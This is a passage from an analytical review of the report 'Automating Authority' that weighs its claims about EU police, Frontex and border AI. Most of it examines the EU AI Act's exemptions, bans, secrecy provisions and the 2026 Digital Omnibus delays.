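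He is more concerned about written police records. Countries can choose to make these searchable, and the Commission is offering them money to connect their records. Police often arrest peaceful protesters, and an arrest creates a file. Jones says that a facial-image search requires an offence that carries a year in prison, but that a search of police records has no such threshold. A government hostile to climate activists or to people who help migrants could then look up what other countries' police have on them. He adds that police files contain many errors and that racialised groups are over-represented in them. Police in the UK, for example, have illegally stored large amounts of data on young Black men.

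Jones doesn't cite a case of police using the system against a protester, so he is warning about what the law makes possible. The risk also depends on which countries join. He credits campaigners with one improvement to the Commission's draft, a requirement that countries assess the data protection risks before they connect their databases. The 2026 proposal would amend Prüm II so that Europol can use it.

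### Frontex at sea

Jones and Lanneau's most serious accusation against Frontex concerns its drones over the Mediterranean. The drones spot boats leaving Libya and Tunisia, and the Libyan coast guard then intercepts people the drones have found. Many of those people face "systematic and widespread abuse" once back in Libya. Jones and Lanneau conclude that Frontex is "directly complicit". Frontex has said publicly that it alerts rescue centres to boats in distress because international law requires it to.

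Both accounts can be true of the same flight. An alert may save people from drowning and also lead to their return to a detention centre, and Frontex knows by now what tends to happen there. But this argument is about surveillance and whom Frontex alerts. A human operator watching a drone's video feed can raise the same alerts, so the interceptions are weak evidence about AI.

The evidence on AI itself is thin. At the end of 2020 Frontex gave a €2.6 million contract to Windward, a company founded by two former Israeli naval officers that sells "predictive risk insights" about ships. Its software combines information on vessels, cargoes and companies into a risk profile of each ship. The software is probably more useful for tracking freighters than rubber dinghies, which have no cargo papers or registered owners. In May 2021 a Frontex representative told an eu-LISA working group that maritime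 "capabilities have been procured and implemented". Jones and Lanneau suspect this meant Windward. The contract should have expired by the time they published in April 2025, even with every possible extension, and they could not establish whether Frontex still used Windward.

The rest is largely planning. Frontex has taken an active interest in PROMENADE, an EU project to build software that predicts how vessels will behave. In its programme for 2024–26, the agency promises "automated/AI based tools" to support coast guards but gives no meaningful detail. It also counts deploying AI systems as one measure of success in monitoring the borders, so it could meet that target even if the systems don't help anyone.

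### Would unbiased data help?

Officials who worry about discrimination in these systems often talk of "debiasing" them, for example by adding under-represented groups to the training data. Jones and Lanneau argue that this does nothing about discrimination in the institutions that use the software. They cite a 2018 study of criminal justice in 12 EU countries, which found ethnic, racial or national disparities at some stages of the process in every country. They say AI may give such a justice system a "veneer of technical objectivity and fairness".

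Their argument is strong where software learns from police decisions. If officers stop and arrest people from one neighbourhood more often, a model trained on arrests will learn where the police go as well as where crime happens, and adding more arrests to the data won't separate the two. Better accuracy can even make matters worse, because a face-matching system that works equally well on everyone will find the people on an unfair watchlist more reliably.

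But correcting bias can prevent harm even if the institution doesn't otherwise change. If a system wrongly matches Black faces more often than white ones, reducing those errors puts fewer innocent Black people under suspicion. Testing can also produce evidence against the institution. An officer's hunch leaves little trace, but auditors can run the same software on thousands of cases and count whom it picks out. Outsiders need to see the tests and the rules to use them this way, and Europol has blacked out large parts of its staff policy on dealing with bias.

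## Does the EU AI Act exempt police, border and security agencies, as he argues?

Jones and Lanneau argue that the EU's AI Act shields police and border agencies from outside scrutiny, with "extremely limited accountability, oversight and transparency measures" for security AI. They are largely right about secrecy. On other points, the summary of *Automating Authority* criticises the Act more harshly than the detailed chapter does, and sometimes more harshly than the Act warrants.

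The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) sets out the Act's four levels of risk for AI systems. Article 5 bans a few practices. High-risk systems are legal, but the organisations that develop them, called providers, must manage risks, document the design and allow for human oversight. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. Annex III lists the high-risk uses in eight areas, including biometrics, law enforcement and migration. Some other systems are subject only to openness rules, such as telling people they are dealing with AI, and the rest are subject to almost no rules under the Act. The preamble to the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) leaves data protection and fundamental rights law in place, so a practice that the Act doesn't ban may still be illegal.

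### National security and people outside the EU

The Act doesn't apply to AI for military, defence or national security purposes. Jones and Lanneau correctly point out that the exemption depends on the purpose, not the agency, so police can benefit from it. But they leave out that Article 2(3) only exempts systems used "exclusively" for those purposes, so cameras that police also use to look for shoplifters stay under the Act. A group of journalists quoted in *Automating Authority* feared that police could freely target climate protests by citing national security, but Jones and Lanneau suspect that it would be more complicated. They cite the academic Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, who argues that the exemption conflicts with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. Until the court rules on the Act, governments will decide in practice what counts as national security.

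Jones and Lanneau also write that people applying for visas from abroad "enjoy none of the protections" that the Act gives people in the EU. This is too broad, because the Act's main duties fall on providers and users of AI, wherever the affected person lives. Annex III includes systems that assess the risk posed by someone who "intends to enter" a member state. A visa applicant in Morocco therefore benefits from the rules on accuracy and human oversight, but doesn't seem to have the Act's right to an explanation of a decision, because Article 2 covers only affected people "located in the Union". Data protection law or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights may entitle the applicant to an explanation, as Jones and Lanneau acknowledge.

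The definition of AI may leave a bigger gap. The Act's preamble excludes software that follows "rules defined solely by natural persons". If officials write the ETIAS risk indicators by hand, the software that compares forms with them may not count as AI, and none of the high-risk duties would then apply to it. Jones and Lanneau assume the Act covers this software.

Jones and Lanneau are also concerned about "data-laundering" through foreign partners. Interpol is building an analysis platform called INSIGHT, which is supposed to match faces and make predictions. The Act doesn't bind Interpol as long as it provides "adequate safeguards", and they fairly complain that the Act doesn't define these safeguards or say who judges them. But they are wrong to suggest that European police could use the results without any legal risk. The exemption covers the foreign or international body that runs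 the system, and under the Act's preamble, EU authorities remain accountable for how they use the system's output.

### What the bans leave out

Article 5 bans AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Police may still use such a system to support a human assessment if "objective and verifiable facts" already link the person to a crime. Jones and Lanneau conclude that police cannot use these techniques on large datasets to single people out. The ban may be narrower than they conclude, because a system that adds other kinds of information to the profile might not count as relying "solely" on profiling.

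The ban also covers only crime. It doesn't stop border or asylum officials from profiling people, and the Protect Not Surveil coalition failed to get it extended to them. The EDPS called the exclusion of administrative offences unconvincing in light of EU case law. *Automating Authority* describes official guidelines on this point as forthcoming, but the Commission had published its non-binding guidelines on the bans two months earlier, on 4 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

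Lawmakers banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but not at borders or police stations, where the Act treats it as high-risk. The EDPS noted that lawmakers based the ban on the imbalance of power, which is even greater when one side is a police officer or border guard. This objection is hard to answer. Annex III, as reproduced by SpringLex, lists "polygraphs or similar tools" for migration control as high-risk only where other EU or national law permits them, so the Act regulates lie detectors at the border but does not itself authorise them.

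The Act also bans sorting people by biometric data to infer their race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. A badly drafted sentence appears to exempt "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Jones and Lanneau set out a narrow and a wide reading, and use the Spanish translation to argue for the wide one. The EDPS has warned against treating the sentence as a "general derogation". The EDPS's view seems better, because the wide reading would let police do what the article prohibits, and one translation out of 24 is weak evidence that lawmakers wanted this.

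### Facial recognition in public places

Jones and Lanneau call remote biometric identification "mass biometric surveillance" and the Act's ban on police use of it in public a "supposed prohibition". The ban has three sets of exceptions, which allow police to use it to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes.

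A government that wants to use these exceptions must first pass a national law, which can be stricter than the Act. Police must limit when and where they search and whom they look for, assess the effects on fundamental rights, and get approval from a court or an independent authority. In urgent cases they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If they don't get it, they must stop and delete the results. The EDPS adds that governments must consider whether they could achieve the same purpose without biometric data. The word "mass" describes the technology fairly, because the cameras have to scan everyone's face to find one person, but it conveys little about these conditions.

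Jones and Lanneau miss a larger gap because they leave "real-time" out of their description of the ban. Article 5 doesn't prohibit police from filming a demonstration and running the faces through a database the next day. The Act classes such searches as high-risk, forbids untargeted use and requires approval for many searches for suspects, but those rules don't apply until December 2027.

The ban doesn't cover border control either, because it applies only to law enforcement. The Act doesn't count checking a traveller's face against their passport as biometric identification, since it only confirms that they are who they say they are.

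Jones and Lanneau say that a Czech proposal for facial recognition in airports was an attempt to get around even these rules. When the German government planned to let police search the internet with facial recognition, the Commission reportedly warned that this would be illegal.

### Who decides that a system is high-risk, and who checks it?

A provider can declare that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or only doing preparatory work for an assessment. The summary of *Automating Authority* says this lets providers "exclude their systems from the safeguards". It omits an important limit, included in the detailed chapter, that a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. Providers therefore can't use this exemption for AI that scores travellers or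 suspects.

Other tools might fall outside the high-risk category. The EU's asylum agency has asked whether software that transcribes asylum interviews would be high-risk. A provider could argue that it isn't because transcription is a narrow procedural task, but an error could make an applicant look dishonest. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on such questions by 2 February 2026 but was still preparing them in May.

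Providers who opt out must document their reasoning and register the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, kept the registration requirement, but providers no longer have to summarise their reasons in the register or list the countries where the system is available. Only the change to the country list affects police and migration systems, because the European Commission's *Article 49* shows that their entries never had to include reasons. Supervisors can still ask to see the full assessment.

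Jones and Lanneau also object that providers of police and migration AI check their own compliance with the Act, without external oversight. This is true of most such systems before launch, but providers of AI for hiring or education also assess themselves. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that outside assessors deal with. Even a provider of a biometric system can assess itself if it fully follows official standards. If it needs or wants an outside assessment of a system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the supervisory authority, usually the data protection authority, carries it out.

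Jones and Lanneau accept that data protection authorities may be the right supervisors but doubt they have the resources. A 2021 study found that 80% of the national authorities lacked the money for their existing duties.

### The "silicon curtain"

Jones and Lanneau's case is strongest on secrecy. The Act creates a public register of high-risk AI, but puts biometric, police, migration and asylum systems in a closed section. Under Article 49, only the Commission and national supervisors can access that section, and even they have to ask for a description of the data a system uses and how it works, because the section doesn't include one.

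The Act has other exceptions for the police. Where the law authorises police to use a chatbot to investigate crime, they needn't tell people that they are talking to a machine, unless the chatbot is one the public uses to report crimes. AI-generated images for police work need no hidden mark showing that they are AI-generated. Jones and Lanneau infer that police want to use such material in operations. This is plausible, but the exceptions are only weak evidence that police plan to do so.

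Jones and Lanneau call all this a "silicon curtain", meant to hide from voters and politicians how, where and when security agencies use AI. They expect it to reduce transparency. Strictly speaking, it leaves transparency unchanged, because no such register existed before and people can still request documents. Jones and Lanneau accept that police may need to keep the details of an investigation secret, but say that the methods available to them should be public. This distinction is sensible, because a list of systems and their purposes would be of little use to a burglar but would let members of parliament ask why a force had bought a particular system.

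Some of their complaints about secrecy go too far. In their summary, they list the right to an explanation among the rights that don't apply to law enforcement, but under the Act people lose this right only where EU or national law makes an exception. The Court of Justice has also ruled, in a case on air passenger data, that people must be able to understand the criteria and programs well enough to decide whether to challenge them.

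The summary also says police and migration authorities get "control" over supervisors' access to technical documents. When such an authority develops its own system, the documents stay on its premises, but supervisors with security clearance must be able to see or copy them immediately. Jones and Lanneau have a better point about "sensitive operational data", a new legal category that supervisors must leave out when they exchange information about these systems. It covers data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings, and the Act doesn't say who decides what qualifies.

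### Tests without consent

Providers may test high-risk systems on real people before launch, normally with their consent. Police tests don't need consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, so Jones and Lanneau are right that police could test AI on people without their knowledge.

Some safeguards remain. A supervisor must approve the plan, the test must not negatively affect the people involved, and the testers must delete personal data afterwards. Jones and Lanneau give six months as the maximum length, but the Act allows a six-month extension. It is unclear how the ban on negative effects would work in a live crowd, because officers are unlikely to ignore a wanted man if the system recognises him.

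The exemption applies only to law enforcement, so officials testing a system for processing asylum claims would need consent, though an asylum seeker may not feel free to refuse. Jones and Lanneau also suspect that agencies could avoid the Act by calling a deployment "research", and point to EU-funded surveillance trials at Greece's land border. The Act exempts research before a product is launched, but not tests in real-world conditions, which seem to include flying a drone over a border.

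### Emergencies and AI hype

Providers must normally show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. In an urgent case involving public security or an imminent threat to life, Article 46 lets police use a system first and request authorisation during or after its use. If the supervisor refuses, police must stop using the system and discard the results, though these may already have led to an arrest or a raid. Jones and Lanneau also point out that governments and the Commission can object to an authorisation, but members of the public cannot.

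They see AI hype in this rule. They argue that by providing for such emergencies, the law implies that AI can deal with them, and they found it "highly doubtful" that any such system existed or would be built. They made that judgement in early 2025, and AI has become far more capable since. It was questionable even then, because police could already use facial recognition to search camera footage for a kidnapped child. Their legal objection doesn't depend on that judgement, because the more useful a system is in an emergency, the more often police will want to use it before anyone has checked it.

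### The delay to 2030

The summary of *Automating Authority* wrongly describes the EU's large databases as having "a total exemption from the law until 2030". Article 111 leaves the Article 5 bans in force and delays the Act's other requirements until 31 December 2030. The delay covers only AI components that are on the market or in service before 2 August 2027, so it won't apply to the AI in ETIAS if that misses the date. The description is not far off in practice, though, since Article 5 doesn't prohibit the profiling of travellers and the bans affect little of what these databases do.

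The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, kept the 2030 date for the databases and postponed the main duties for other systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The EU's reason was that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The delay also gives police 16 more months to bring in systems under the more lenient rules for existing AI. Those systems have to comply only after a significant change in design, or by 2 August 2030 if they are meant for public authorities. The same rules cover later copies of the same model.

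Jones and Lanneau wrote in 2025 that the exemptions gave authorities "carte blanche" until the end of the decade. This left out data protection law and the Act's bans, but the Omnibus has since made the claim more accurate.

The bans have applied since February 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement action in the first year. The European Commission says the enforcement rules applied only from August 2026. Most of the governments it consulted saw no need to change the list of bans, mainly because they had little experience of applying it.

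### What did the police lobby achieve?

In May 2022 Europe's police chiefs publicly called for specific exemptions from the Act. Some exemptions are easy to defend. An undercover chatbot would be useless if it had to disclose that it was a machine, and a police force can't ask everyone in a crowd for consent before testing a camera. These arguments don't justify hiding the existence of whole types of system.

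Police also lobbied less openly, through the European Clearing Board. Senior officers from EU countries set up this informal group, which connects national forces to Europol's Innovation Lab. According to a Europol document obtained by Jones and Lanneau, the board's AI group "triggered important changes in the Council position" on the definition of AI, the classification of systems, remote biometrics, fingerprinting and the duty to publish which systems police use.

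The final Act does keep police systems out of the public register. But the board had an interest in overstating its success, and national governments, especially France's, were pushing in the same direction. In the detailed chapter, Jones and Lanneau say only that the secrecy "appears to be the result of lobbying by police officials". They are less cautious in their summary, where they say the loopholes are partly "the result of lobbying by the police themselves".

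Their objection to how the board worked doesn't depend on whether it succeeded. The board publishes no agendas or minutes and answers only to police and interior ministry officials, so campaigners for a public register could not know what it was telling governments.
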